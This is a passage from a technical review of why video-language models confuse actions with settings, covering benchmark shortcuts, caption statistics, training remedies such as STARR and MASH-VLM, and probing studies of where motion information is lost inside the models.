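| GPT-5-nano | 24.5% | 56.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0% | 14.9% | 19.2% |
| People | 94.9% | 100.0% | 96.1% |

When they erred, the models chose the answer that the text made most plausible between 56% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. So they often guessed, at least when the prompt made guessing easy.

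Gemini's results also show why a blank video is a poor test by itself. Gemini rarely reported that the screen was blank, yet it did far better than the other models when the video contradicted the text. A model that fails to report a blank screen may still use what a normal video shows.

Sethuraman and colleagues also measured how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B's next-word probabilities changed when a blank screen replaced the real video. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 4.27 with a neutral question but only 0.48 when the prompt spelled out a recipe before asking for the last action. With the recipe in the prompt, the video had little effect on the model's next-word prediction.

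In *Video-Oasis*, Lim and colleagues also gave the model Eagle2.5 the exact part of the video that contained the answer. Its score rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on the questions that had survived their filter, but only from 78.0% to 80.8% on the guessable ones. The guessable questions left less room for improvement, but the extra help also corrected a smaller share of the errors on them, about 13% compared with 24% on the others. This suggests that when the model could guess, it depended less on finding the right moment.

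The defence is stronger for the best recent models. Song and colleagues collected 840 of the hardest questions from existing benchmarks, after removing those that small open models could answer. With tools for selecting frames, GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3% with the video and 18.7% without it, so it couldn't have reached the higher score from the wording alone. Human volunteers scored 55.0%. However, the questions test many skills besides following actions, and being able to inspect frames affected the answers. In one question, the video shows a butterfly emerging from its chrysalis, played backwards. Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the backward transformation when it had tools, but without them it answered that the insect was turning into a butterfly.

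## How training ties actions to places

Video-language models learn mostly by predicting text. For each captioned clip, the training algorithm adjusts the model to make each word of the caption more probable. If the setting already makes the right verb probable, learning to follow the movement improves the predictions only a little.

### What is left for the movement to add

The loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose half the clips in a collection show someone swinging a golf club and the other half show someone walking. A model with no information about a clip gives each action a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 1 bit.

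Now suppose the place identifies the right action in 95% of the clips. A model that has learned this gives the action that fits the place a probability of 0.95, and its average loss falls to

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

Using the place to predict the action lowers the model's training loss by 0.71 bits per clip. Even if the model then learned to recognise the movement perfectly, the loss could fall by only the remaining 0.29 bits.

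If a model learned the movement first, it would save the whole bit, and learning the place would save nothing more. The argument therefore depends on the model learning the place first. This is likely because the image encoder has usually learned to recognise places and objects from still pictures before it processes any video. The golf course is also visible in every frame, while the swing may appear in only two frames out of 16.

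Once a model has learned the setting, training does less to teach it the movement. When a model chooses between two actions, each clip changes it in proportion to the probability it gave the wrong action. At the start, that probability is 0.5 for every clip. After the model has learned a setting that indicates the right action in 19 clips out of 20, the probability is 0.05 for those clips and 0.95 for the other one, which averages 0.095. The training signal for learning the movement is then about a fifth as strong as it was, and half of it comes from the one clip in 20 where the setting indicates the wrong action. If the setting identified the action in only 80% of clips, learning the movement could still reduce the average loss by 0.72 bits per clip.

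This explains why a model might learn movement slowly, but not why it would never learn it. Reaching the lowest possible loss requires using both the scene and the movement, so enough exceptions should eventually teach the model the movement, as long as the sampled frames show it. If they don't, the model can do no better than predict the scene prior. If that prior gives a swing a probability of 0.95 on a golf course, a model that always writes its most probable word will report a swing on every golf course.

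The 95% is only an illustration, but backgrounds do predict actions well in real collections. When Kobayashi and colleagues painted the people out of UCF101 clips, TimeSformer kept 69.2% of its usual accuracy and still got about 64% of clips right, with 101 actions to choose from. The background can predict even actions that people recognise only when they see the frames in order. On 32 Kinetics actions that earlier researchers had selected for this reason, TimeSformer kept 77.0% of its accuracy.

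A small captioning experiment also suggests that movement adds little at first. In *Keyframes First, Motion Second*, B K, Nepal and Regmi (2026) trained a captioning model on 2,500 clips and scored its captions by how well they matched human ones. Adding tokens that carried motion information lowered the score by 0.55 points, which was within the margin of error, while improving how the model processed still frames raised it by 5.4. The score gives nouns a lot of weight, but there was no clear gain on the main verbs either. However, the motion encoders were trained from scratch on very little data. Encoders with more training added 1.3 points on average, which was also within the margin of error.

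### What training captions mention

A model can't learn to describe a movement from captions that leave it out. Existing counts give a rough estimate of how often captions mention actions, places and clothing, though they don't separate the three neatly.

In *LocoMotion*, Doughty, Thoker and Snoek (2024) counted parts of speech in ten video caption datasets and found that nouns were the most common in all of them. In two of the datasets, the nouns alone were enough to identify 87% and 82% of the captions. When a model learns by matching clips to captions, the verb adds nothing once the nouns have identified the right caption. Doughty and colleagues point out that each caption is written without regard to the other clips, so its writer has no reason to mention what distinguishes one clip from a similar one. But nouns also name people and objects, so these figures don't measure how often captions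 mention places.

Some captions mention actions much more often than places or clothes. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) lists the most frequent words in its video captions. "Play" has a frequency of 0.173 and "sit" is at 0.083, while "kitchen" is at 0.022 and "wear" is at 0.012. No garment appears among the most common nouns. The study was about how people perceive social behaviour, so its captions probably focus on people more than most captions do.

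A verb doesn't necessarily teach movement, either. "Sit", "hold" and "stand" describe postures that a single frame can show. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, measured how much a still picture lowers a model's loss on each word of a text:

gain = loss without the picture − loss with the picture

The gain was 6.08 for "black", 5.10 for "standing" and 4.22 for "sitting", but only 0.03 for "a". Standard training counts the loss on all these words equally, so in a 100-word caption, the fraction of a bit that depends on the movement is a very small part of the total loss.

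Captions rarely describe the order of events, at least for pictures. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched image captions for words such as "before" and "after", then checked samples by hand. They estimated that 0.2% of captions in LAION-2B, a huge web dataset, actually described a relation in time. The word "black" alone appeared in 3.2%. They attribute the difference to reporting bias, people's habit of leaving out what seems obvious or irrelevant. Someone captioning a photo of a boy throwing a ball won't add that the ball will fall afterwards. More data of the same kind didn't fix the problem, but giving caption writers explicit instructions helped.

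Captions in datasets built for motion contain more verbs. *MotionAtlas* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these datasets. Its own captions averaged 23 verbs in 212 words, while those of an earlier collection, TarsierRecap, averaged 13 in 74. The longer captions mention more actions, but a smaller share of their words are verbs. In *Sekai2*, an average of 26 words describe the movement of the surroundings and 27 describe the camera, while fewer describe the subject's own movement.

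Models can guess the answers to many of the questions used in later training from the wording, as they can with test questions. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini only the text of 263,071 training questions about videos and images, and it answered 30.9% correctly. Some of those correct answers were presumably lucky guesses. A model trained on only the remaining questions scored up to 6.2 points higher on general video tests than it did when trained on all of them.

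### When richer captions lead to invented actions

In *Beyond Scene Shortcuts*, Zhu, Huang and Zhao (2026) report that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) on more detailed action captions can produce longer descriptions of actions that never happened, even though such captions might seem the obvious remedy. They call this environment-grounded action hallucination, a kind of action-scene hallucination in which static surroundings lead the model to report an action. For example, after ordinary fine-tuning, a model described a shot-put video as if it showed long jump, which they attribute to background objects such as a horizontal bar.

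Two causes have been proposed for the link between actions and places. The first is a visual shortcut. Scenery and large objects stay in view throughout the clip, so a model can link them to the caption's words more easily than it can link a brief movement. The second is word association. Captions that mention a kitchen often mention opening drawers and taking out bowls, so a model that has just written "kitchen" assigns these actions a higher probability. It can then describe them in detail even when the visual evidence is weak.

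Other experiments support the second cause. According to *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), the words models invent in image captions depend less on the picture than accurate words do. Shin, Kim and Kim (*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, 2026) tested what a model learns from text when the scene can't reveal the answer. The answer options in their questions described different actions with the same objects, such as moving something left or right. They removed the questions Qwen2.5-VL-7B could reliably answer without the video, then fine-tuned the model on the rest.

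| Test | With video, before → after | Text only, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the training questions | 49.1% → 89.6% | 19.3% → 49.8% |
| Perception Test, an unfamiliar dataset | 61.1% → 61.1% | 21.3% → 38.3% |

The model learned to use the video, but it also learned to guess from the wording of the options. The text-only gains are partly an artefact, because removing the questions that the original model guessed correctly pushed its score below chance, and almost any change in how it guessed would then have raised the score. Perception Test questions have three options, so 38.3% is only about five points above chance. The result on the first dataset is stronger, and the fine-tuned model was also quite confident in its guesses there without the video.

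Shin and colleagues then limited the fine-tuning so that it could hardly change how the model processed text on its own. The text-only gain on the first dataset dropped from 30.5 points to 6.0. Accuracy with the video stayed almost the same on that dataset, at 89.2%, and rose to 64.3% on Perception Test, so the model evidently didn't need the shortcut to learn the task.

A third cause may be that detailed captions describe things the model can't make out. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) tested this with still images in *Bridging the Visual Gap*. They asked a small model about the details in its training captions and removed those it failed to identify. After training on the edited captions, the model made fewer false statements in its own captions. Human raters found that the share fell from 33.4% to 17.1%, although the captions also covered fewer true details. However, removing details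 at random worked nearly as well. By an automatic measure, the share of false statements was 47.2% with the original captions, 34.7% after random removal and 33.7% after targeted removal. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from simpler captions in general.

The evidence that richer captions do harm on average is weak. In Zhu and colleagues' study, annotators checked captions of 400 videos without knowing which model had written them. The original model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reported at least one unsupported action in 29.78% of its captions and covered 66.41% of the true actions. After ordinary fine-tuning on the action captions, those figures were 28.76% and 70.23%. The invented actions in the selected examples are real errors, but fine-tuning did not make such errors more common overall. Liu and colleagues found that adding general motion captions to the training data raised Qwen3-VL-4B's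 score on MotionBench from 55.9% to 60.5%, and detailed descriptions of how marked people and objects moved raised it to 61.9%. MotionBench is multiple-choice, so it doesn't measure how often a model invents actions in its own descriptions.

### Spliced clips and a reward for attention

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is STARR (Staged Attention Rectification and Reinforcement). They trained it on FineActionR&R, a dataset they built from public videos. People wrote detailed captions for the action clips and marked when each action started and ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated questions about how and why the actions happened, and 6,134 further questions on topics such as order, duration and causes.

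The first stage splices each action clip, at a random position, into a series of unrelated clips in which nobody does anything significant. The model receives the whole video, V, but has to produce the caption of the action clip alone. If that caption consists of the words y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | V, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This method uses the ordinary captioning loss and changes only the video. It might place a shot-put clip between a clip of a forest and one of an empty street. Neither place helps predict the caption, so the model has to find the part of the video that does.

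The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes four captions for each video, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more probable. Part of the reward depends on attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each visual token when it produces a word. A copy of the model from just before the current training step processes the video with the human caption, and the quarter of the visual tokens that receive the most attention from the caption's words become the "action-relevant" tokens.

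For each selected token i, the next step averages the attention it receives over the T words of the new caption:

aᵢ = (1/T) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention from word j to token i. If ā is the average of aᵢ over all the selected tokens, the reward has these parts:

R_abs = min(ā / τₘ, 1)

R_rel = (ā − ā_min) / (ā_max − ā_min + ε)

R_mean = 0.7 R_abs + 0.3 R_rel

R_var = max(0, 1 − Var(aᵢ) / τᵥ)

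R = 0.7 R_mean + 0.3 R_var

R_abs rewards strong attention to the selected tokens, up to a threshold τₘ. R_rel compares the caption with the others in its batch. In its formula, ā_min and ā_max are the lowest and highest averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. R_var rewards spreading attention evenly over the selected tokens and falls to zero when the variance reaches a second threshold, τᵥ.

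Suppose four captions have average attention equal to 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of τₘ. The third caption has an R_abs of 0.8 and an R_rel of 0.5, so its R_mean is 0.71. If its variance is half of τᵥ, its R_var is 0.5 and its total reward is about 0.65.

Other rewards favour captions that share words with the human-written caption and have a suitable length. The length reward is needed because attention is easier to keep high in short captions. A further reward favours captions that leave out irrelevant scenery, as judged by another language model.

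The complete training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MotionBench by 3.01 points, from 54.83% to 57.84%. The model gained 4.82 points on questions about the order of actions but lost 1.75 on counting repetitions. The matched controls in the paper's appendix isolate what each part of the training contributed.

| Training | MotionBench | Captions with an unsupported action | True actions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
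| None (original model) | 54.83% | 29.78% | 66.41% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.27% | 28.76% | 70.23% |
| Fine-tuning with spliced clips | 55.83% | 25.24% | 71.91% |
| Spliced clips and basic reinforcement learning | 56.21% | 23.53% | 72.74% |
| The same plus the attention reward | 56.68% | 21.30% | 74.28% |
| The same plus the attention and scenery rewards | 57.84% | 19.71% | 75.55% |

Each step raised the MotionBench score by about half a point, except the last, which added 1.16. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so it's hard to say which steps mattered. The caption results are clearer. Splicing reduced the share of captions with unsupported actions by 3.52 points (95% confidence interval 1.73 to 5.31), and the attention reward reduced it by another 2.23 (0.78 to 3.68). The models also described more of the true actions, so they weren't avoiding errors by saying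 less.

The controls matter even more for the researchers' own test of how and why actions happen. The model's score rose from 45.29% to 91.50%, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same kinds of material also raised it to 85.86%.

### Does the remedy break the link?

The spliced action clip keeps its own background, so the throwing circle still predicts the caption, although the forest and the empty street no longer do. A model could find the clip by looking for the only part of the video with a busy person, then guess the action from the sports field. In the earlier example, the place would still save 0.71 bits, but training on swapped backgrounds directly breaks the link between action and place.

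Zhu and colleagues ran a test relevant to this objection, using 100 pairs of videos that showed different actions in the same scene. Models with ordinary fine-tuning got 54 pairs right, and splicing raised this to 71. The scene prior is the same for both videos in a pair, so the improvement must have come from something else, which could be the movement but could also be posture or an object in someone's hand. The test also doesn't show how a model would answer if the setting suggested the wrong action, as in the boxing match in the library. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that splicing leaves the scene and object cues inside the action clip.

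The attention reward is circular because it treats the tokens that the model already attends to most as the relevant ones. If the model attends to the horizontal bar while processing "throws the shot", the bar can be among the selected tokens, and training will then reward the model for attending to it again. R_var could make this worse, since it favours giving the bar as much attention as the thrower's arm.

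Zhu and colleagues added the reward for leaving out scenery because they noticed that some of the selected tokens showed static background objects. They also compared the selected tokens with the times and places where annotators had marked the action. The overlap was 44.06%, versus 20.46% for the same number of random tokens. The selection is much better than chance, but it still seems to include a good deal besides the action.

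The attention reward reduced invented actions even without the scenery reward and despite the imperfect selection. But it may have helped simply by making the model rely more on the video and less on the words it had already written. A control that rewarded attention to random visual tokens could test this, but the experiments didn't include one.

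## Where movement is lost or ignored inside the model

Training gives a model little reason to follow movement, but that doesn't show where inside the model information about movement is lost or ignored. When a model calls a golfer's walk a swing, the information about the walk may never have reached the language model, which Sethuraman and colleagues call an encoding failure. Or it may have arrived but been outweighed by the model's learned association between golf courses and swings, which they call a prior override.

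The right fix depends on where the failure occurs. Changing the language model cannot restore movement that the visual tokens no longer contain, and a better encoder does not help if the language model already receives the movement information but does not use it.

### What each explanation predicts

Three kinds of experiment can help tell the explanations apart.

| Experiment | If the movement is lost | If the setting outweighs it |
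|---|---|---|
| Give the model more frames | Accuracy rises if sparse sampling caused the loss | Accuracy changes little |
| Train a probe on the visual tokens | The probe does no better than chance | The probe succeeds where the model's answers fail |
| Lightly fine-tune the language model | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy rises quickly |

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors while leaving the model unchanged. If the probe can distinguish a golfer walking from a golfer swinging, the vectors contain that information in an easily usable form. Light fine-tuning usually means LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a network's layers and keeps the original weights fixed.

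None of these experiments is decisive. Extra frames also give a language model more evidence to weigh against its prior, so they can help under either explanation. A probe can succeed by detecting posture instead of movement, and it can fail because the information is present in a form too complex for it to decode. Fine-tuning may teach a network something new instead of uncovering something it already had.

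### Losses before the language model

Sparse sampling and pooling can both permanently remove information about movement, so using more frames should help. It does up to a point, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro on short events and InternVL3 on Zhou and colleagues' pasted clips.

More frames don't help if a model can't combine them. Sethuraman and colleagues replaced each frame of a video with four mostly black ones, each showing a different 19% of the picture in thin vertical strips. Of the questions about time that people had answered correctly on the original videos, they still got 97% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, although it received 24 frames per second. Part of the drop may be due to caution, because the model could also answer that the video didn't show enough.

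In another test, Sethuraman and colleagues cut a picture into quarters and showed them either one after another or together in a single frame. Gemini scored 40% with the quarters in sequence and 76% with them together, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4% and 48%. The strange look of the strips is therefore probably not the main cause. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder design contributes to the problem. The encoder merges frames in pairs, using filters that treat the two frames almost identically and so mostly average them. It never compares one pair with another, so the language model has to do that.

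Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, measured how much pooling hurts performance on a task that depends on order. The task is to identify whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards, and the clips show events that can't naturally run in reverse. People scored 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9%, where guessing would score 50%.

Han and colleagues connected a language model to InternVideo2, an encoder that compares frames itself, and fine-tuned the combination on forward and reversed clips. They varied only the connecting network. The encoder's output had 16 time steps, each with a 16-by-16 grid of patches. One connector kept all 16 steps and pooled each grid to 4 by 4, while another kept 8-by-8 grids but pooled time to four steps. Both produce 256 tokens, but the model scored 92.0% with all 16 time steps and 78.8% with four. With 1,024 tokens, the gap was smaller,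 at 95.1% versus 91.8%. A third connector, the Q-Former, uses a fixed set of learned queries to gather information from the whole video. With it, the model scored near chance at both token counts.

Training an encoder to match clips with captions also made the order harder to read. A probe on InternVideo2's final layer scored 81.1% before this stage and 49.5% after it, perhaps because nouns alone are often enough to find the right caption. But the information was still there, since a complete model built on the caption-trained encoder reached 82.6% after training on reversed clips.

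The evidence conflicts for encoders that process frames separately. Han and colleagues' probe scored 50.7% on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, while a probe by Sethuraman and colleagues scored 73.1% on the same forward-or-backward question. The probes' designs may explain much of the difference. Han and colleagues' probe adds up the vectors from all the frames, with weights that depend on their content. If each vector describes one moment and doesn't record when it occurred, the sum is the same in either direction, so the probe can't tell the two apart. Sethuraman and colleagues gave their probe the frames' features in sequence, so it could compare them.

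Han and colleagues also fine-tuned the full Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models, which do receive the order of the frames, and both stayed at about 50%. This is better evidence that movement is lost inside the model, although the models may not have been trained enough for a hard task.

Another experiment shows that a probe can miss information that is present. In *Mind the Temporal Gap*, Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a car in a simulated video was driving forwards or backwards. On Qwen2.5-VL, their main probe scored 50.0% just before the connector and 97.5% just after it. The connector receives only the encoder's output, so the information must have been there already and the earlier probe missed it. Sethuraman and colleagues believe Qwen2.5-VL never encodes camera movement, such as panning and zooming, because their probe scored only 39.3% at the encoder,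 with chance at 25%. That probe may also have missed information.

### Where people stand and which way they face

A model might also lose information that people get from bodies and use to judge a social scene. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (Qin and Isik, 2025) tested this with silent three-second clips of two people. Human raters had rated each clip on five scales: the size of the scene, the distance between the people, how much they faced each other, whether they were communicating, and whether they were physically interacting.

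Qin and Isik estimated the 3D positions of 45 points on each body, giving 270 numbers per clip. They used a simple regression to predict the ratings from these numbers, and did the same with the best layer of each of 351 vision networks. The body positions predicted whether the people faced each other better than 99% of the networks did, physical interaction better than 98%, communication better than 76% and distance better than 74%. Only the advantage on facing was statistically significant.

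Twelve numbers giving each person's position and facing direction predicted the human ratings almost as well as all 270, with an average correlation only 0.03 lower. Without depth, the correlation was 0.29 lower than with the full set. Adding the 12 numbers to the networks' own features improved predictions of facing for 99% of the networks, so most of them didn't provide this information in an easily readable form.

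That doesn't mean they had lost it. Qin and Isik also tested the internal features of 4D Humans, the network that had estimated most of the body positions. Its best layer did worse than the average network, although its output did very well after a second network corrected the depth. The regressions also had only 177 training clips, which makes it easier to find a pattern in 12 numbers than in the 4,732 that represented each network's features.

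The study provides little evidence about movement because Qin and Isik averaged each body point over all 90 frames of a clip. Their measure therefore captures posture and layout, and would mostly miss a wave of the hand. The study also used image and video encoders without a language model attached.

### Movement that arrives but goes unread

A model can preserve the order of the frames and still fail to use it. With Qwen2.5-7B as the language model, Han and colleagues' best design kept the order through its encoder and connector, but scored 50.7% on forward and reversed clips after general training alone. It scored 98.1% when training included such clips. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) takes a similar approach to training, using reversed, re-timed and shuffled clips to teach the language model to use what the unchanged video encoder already provides.

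Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *Which Way Did It Move?* They showed LLaVA-Video-7B a single shape moving left, right, up or down on a plain background and asked it to choose the direction from four options in random order. They also trained probes at successive points in the model.

| Where the direction was read | Correct |
|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder | 99.8% |
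| Probe on the connector's output | 96.5% |
| Probe on visual tokens inside the language model | 98.1% |
| Probe on the vector that produces the answer | 95.3% |
| The model's own answer | 27.6% |

The direction was easy to read even in the vector from which the model wrote its answer, yet its accuracy was close to chance. A plain background gives no reason to expect a shape to move left rather than right, so no scene prior could have outweighed the movement. The model hadn't learned to connect its internal signal to the words for direction. Lee and colleagues estimate that at most 0.91% of the examples in one of its training datasets depended on direction. Some models did better, including the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 69.5% on the same clips.

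Cars mostly go forwards, so a viewer would expect the car in a driving video to do the same. Sreeram and colleagues asked six open models which way the car was going, and every model answered "forward" for all 200 forward clips and all 200 backward ones. The models did the same on 20 real videos. Probes on the tokens that four of the models pass to their language models still identified the direction with 93.75% to 100% accuracy, and LoRA fine-tuning raised all six models to 100%.

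These results look like a strong case of outweighing, but Sreeram and colleagues didn't test single or shuffled frames. They acknowledge that the probes and the fine-tuned models may have relied on some aspect of how the simulated clips looked. They also tested each fine-tuned model on only 80 clips per task, from the same simulator as its training clips.

The signal may also weaken from layer to layer inside the language model. When Sethuraman and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B for forward and reversed playback, accuracy fell from 67.9% at layer 9 to 51.4% at layer 18. They conclude that learned expectations override the direction of playback between those layers. But the probes read only the last visual token, and the information could have moved elsewhere. *Map the Flow* (2025) found that models compare frames in their early and middle layers and then connect the results to language,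 according to *SPOD* (2026), which proposes a way to recover suppressed evidence about time. The signal might therefore fade from a visual token after the model has already passed it on.

Interventions can show whether a model uses a signal. In *Before It Fades* (2026), researchers stopped the position that produces the answer from reading any other token, one layer at a time. They found that this position gathers information about time at particular layers and relies on it for the answer, but the information fades in later layers. Compensating for the fading improved temporal reasoning in all the models tested. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct intervention, in which changing the parts of LLaVA-Video's internal vectors that mark time steered what the model reported.

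Lee and colleagues' attempt to repair LLaVA-Video-7B shows that neither explanation is complete. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained the connector and small LoRA adapters on 100,000 simple videos. Accuracy rose to 99.7% on new videos of the same kind, but was only 61.0% on videos of photographed objects moving across natural backgrounds. A probe scored 12.1 points higher on those videos, or about 73%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the signal becoming harder to read, and the rest from the model failing to use what was still readable.

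Lee and colleagues found that each direction of movement shifted the model's internal vector in a similar way across the different kinds of video, but that the shift was smaller in complex scenes. Restoring its usual size raised accuracy by up to 15.5 points, which shows that the shift influences the answer. This is weaker evidence that the smaller shift caused the errors, because the researchers used the correct direction to choose which shift to strengthen. Pushing a model towards the right answer could raise accuracy even if the errors had another cause.

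Their remedy, DeltaDirect, strengthens the signal without being given the answer at test time. During training, it takes the average change in the visual tokens from one frame to the next:

δₜ = (1/N) Σₙ (Fₜ₊₁,ₙ − Fₜ,ₙ)

Here Fₜ,ₙ is the nth of N visual tokens in frame t. A linear function predicts the object's direction of movement from δₜ, and its error is added to the training loss, which pushes the connector to preserve that direction. DeltaDirect raised accuracy on the photographs over natural backgrounds from 61.0% to 72.5%. On real videos, where chance was 39.7%, average accuracy was 43.1% for the original model, 58.6% after training on the simple videos and 64.5% with DeltaDirect. Applying the extra loss instead to the vector that produces the answer reduced accuracy on the artificial videos almost to chance, so the loss worked better before the language model, even though the failure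 appeared at the model's output.

### Keeping movement and appearance apart

Bae and colleagues, who built MASH-VLM to reduce action-scene hallucination, give a more specific explanation of how appearance can outweigh movement. They blame two features of the language model. Its attention mixes tokens that describe movement with tokens that describe appearance, and its standard position coding can place one kind of token nearer to the question than the other.

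MASH-VLM starts with separate spatial and temporal tokens. The spatial tokens average each patch over several frames, so they mostly describe what stays in view. The temporal tokens include two summaries of each frame and one average difference for each pair of neighbouring frames. With 16 frames and a 24-by-24 grid of patches, this would make 47 temporal tokens and 576 spatial ones.

A language model updates each token by attending to others. The weight that token i gives to token j is

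wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ + mᵢₖ)

where sᵢⱼ measures how relevant token j is to token i, and m is a mask. Normally, the mask only stops tokens from attending to later ones. Bae and colleagues also set mᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever one token is spatial and the other temporal, which makes the weight zero. Temporal tokens can still attend to earlier temporal tokens, spatial tokens can attend to one another in both directions, and the words of the question can attend to both kinds. In the library clip, the bookshelves could then no longer alter the tokens for the punch before the question reads them.

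The position coding, called RoPE, rotates pairs of numbers in each vector by an angle that depends on the token's position. As a result, the relevance score depends on the distance between two tokens:

s ∝ q · R(b − a)k

Here q comes from a question token at position a, k comes from a visual token at position b, and R(b − a) is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. In the example with 16 frames, the temporal tokens would take positions 1 to 47, the spatial tokens 48 to 623, and the question would start at 624. The start of the question would be one step from the nearest spatial token and 577 steps from the nearest temporal token. Bae and colleagues argue that this difference can make the model rely too much on the spatial tokens.

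MASH-VLM's balanced positions number the spatial tokens 1 to 576 and the temporal tokens 530 to 576, and start the question at 577, so the last token of each kind is one step from the start of the question. MASH-VLM uses these positions for half of the rotated pairs and the ordinary ones for the other half, so tokens that share a balanced position remain distinguishable.

Bae and colleagues added these changes in stages and tested each version on UNSCENE, their benchmark of unusual and empty places, and on MVBench, a general video test.

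| Version | UNSCENE average | MVBench |
|---|---|---|
| No mask between the two kinds | 42.10% | 55.44% |
| Temporal tokens can't attend to spatial ones | 41.89% | 55.29% |
| Spatial tokens can't attend to temporal ones | 42.14% | 55.09% |
| Neither can attend to the other | 45.36% | 55.51% |
| Same mask, balanced positions only | 50.80% | 56.39% |
| Same mask, balanced and ordinary positions | 57.85% | 57.58% |

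Blocking attention in one direction made no real difference. Blocking it in both directions added 3.26 points, and the new position coding added another 12.49, so position coding mattered far more than blocking attention. The complete model also needed extensive training to benefit. It averaged 37.49% on UNSCENE with the language model frozen, 44.31% with LoRA, and 57.85% when Bae and colleagues trained all of the language model's weights. The frozen language model was never trained with the new mask and positions, so its low score doesn't show that the movement information was missing.

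MASH-VLM's gains came from empty places and from naming the place, so the averages don't show that it got better at recognising what people do. On actions in unusual places it scored 38.39%, below ST-LLM's 44.37%. If appearance had been crowding out movement, MASH-VLM's changes should have helped there too. Bae and colleagues don't report that category for the intermediate versions, so the changes may have helped, but the finished model still scored below ST-LLM, which doesn't have them.

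A further test suggests that the temporal tokens carry useful information about actions. When MASH-VLM received only spatial tokens, its score on actions in unusual places fell to 27.15%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With only temporal tokens, it scored 33.13%. But it also named the place correctly in 62.15% of cases using those tokens alone, so they contain a lot of information about the scene too. Each frame summary describes the whole picture. In an earlier comparison, adding the tokens that record only differences between frames raised the UNSCENE average by just one point.

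### What a little training can uncover

If a network already contains the information it needs, a small amount of training should make that information usable. Garcia and Isik tried such training with human judgments in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*. They collected 49,484 judgments from 245 participants, using 250 three-second clips of two people. Participants watched three clips at a time and were asked to focus on what the people were doing and pick the odd one out.

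They then fine-tuned several video encoders with LoRA, changing less than 2% of each network's parameters. The training moved a clip's vector closer to that of the clip people had grouped it with and away from that of the odd one out. It also matched the similarities across a larger set of clips to the human ones. On 50 clips left out of training, the similarities in V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained on video without captions, explained 0.087 of the variance in human judgments before fine-tuning and 0.172 after. Inconsistency in the human judgments limited the maximum to about 0.213.

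Fine-tuning also changed where attention fell in a related encoder, V-JEPA 2.1. Garcia and Isik describe a shift from the surroundings to faces, gaze and interacting bodies. When reporting their results, however, they say the original network often concentrated on one person's torso, while the fine-tuned one spread its attention over both people and their hands. They measured a change in the attention pattern across all 250 clips, but their evidence of where attention moved comes from selected examples.

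Garcia and Isik conclude that the encoders already carried enough social information and needed only the right training signal to make it usable. The small number of changed parameters and training clips supports this, as does a test on videos of moving geometric shapes, which have no faces and almost no background. A simple classifier labeled the interactions as friendly, neutral or adversarial from V-JEPA 2.1's features. Its accuracy rose from 55% before the encoder was fine-tuned to 81% afterward, close to the roughly 83% agreement among people, although the fine-tuning used no videos of shapes.

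The same test also weakens their conclusion. The classifier was a probe trained on 400 videos of shapes, and it didn't detect the missing information in the original encoder. LoRA changes what a network computes in every attention layer, so it may have built new features from simpler ones. Two per cent of V-JEPA 2's roughly 300 million parameters is as many as six million, enough that LoRA could have done more than change how existing features are read.

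The gains do not have to come from movement either. CLIP processed seven still frames separately and averaged them, so it had no information about their order, but fine-tuning still raised its match to human judgments from 0.127 to 0.156. Part of the gain also had little to do with human perception. When Garcia and Isik trained V-JEPA 2.1 on similarities between written captions instead of human judgments, its score rose from 0.058 to 0.123, about three fifths of the improvement from training on human judgments.

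## Inferring goals from the setting

A person's goal isn't visible in a video, but it can often be inferred from the setting. Most people in kitchens are cooking, so a viewer who says that a woman in a kitchen wants to make a meal will usually be right without watching what she does. The scene prior applies to both goals and actions, and in both cases the viewer should revise it based on what the person does.

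Suppose 90% of the people filmed in kitchens are cooking and 10% are packing to move house. A woman takes jars out of a cupboard, which is equally likely for either goal, so the probability that she is cooking stays at 0.9. Then she wraps each jar in newspaper. If wrapping is 100 times as likely for someone packing as for someone cooking, the odds become 100 to 9 in favor of packing, and the probability that she is cooking drops to 9/109, or about 0.08. A model that fails to detect the wrapping will still classify her as cooking.

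Goals can be easier to guess than actions because they last longer. Wrapping a jar takes a few seconds, but packing up a kitchen takes an afternoon, and the boxes and newspaper may be in view the whole time. A single frame could then be enough to guess the goal correctly, although the same frame could also show someone unpacking after a move.

### When the usual goal is wrong

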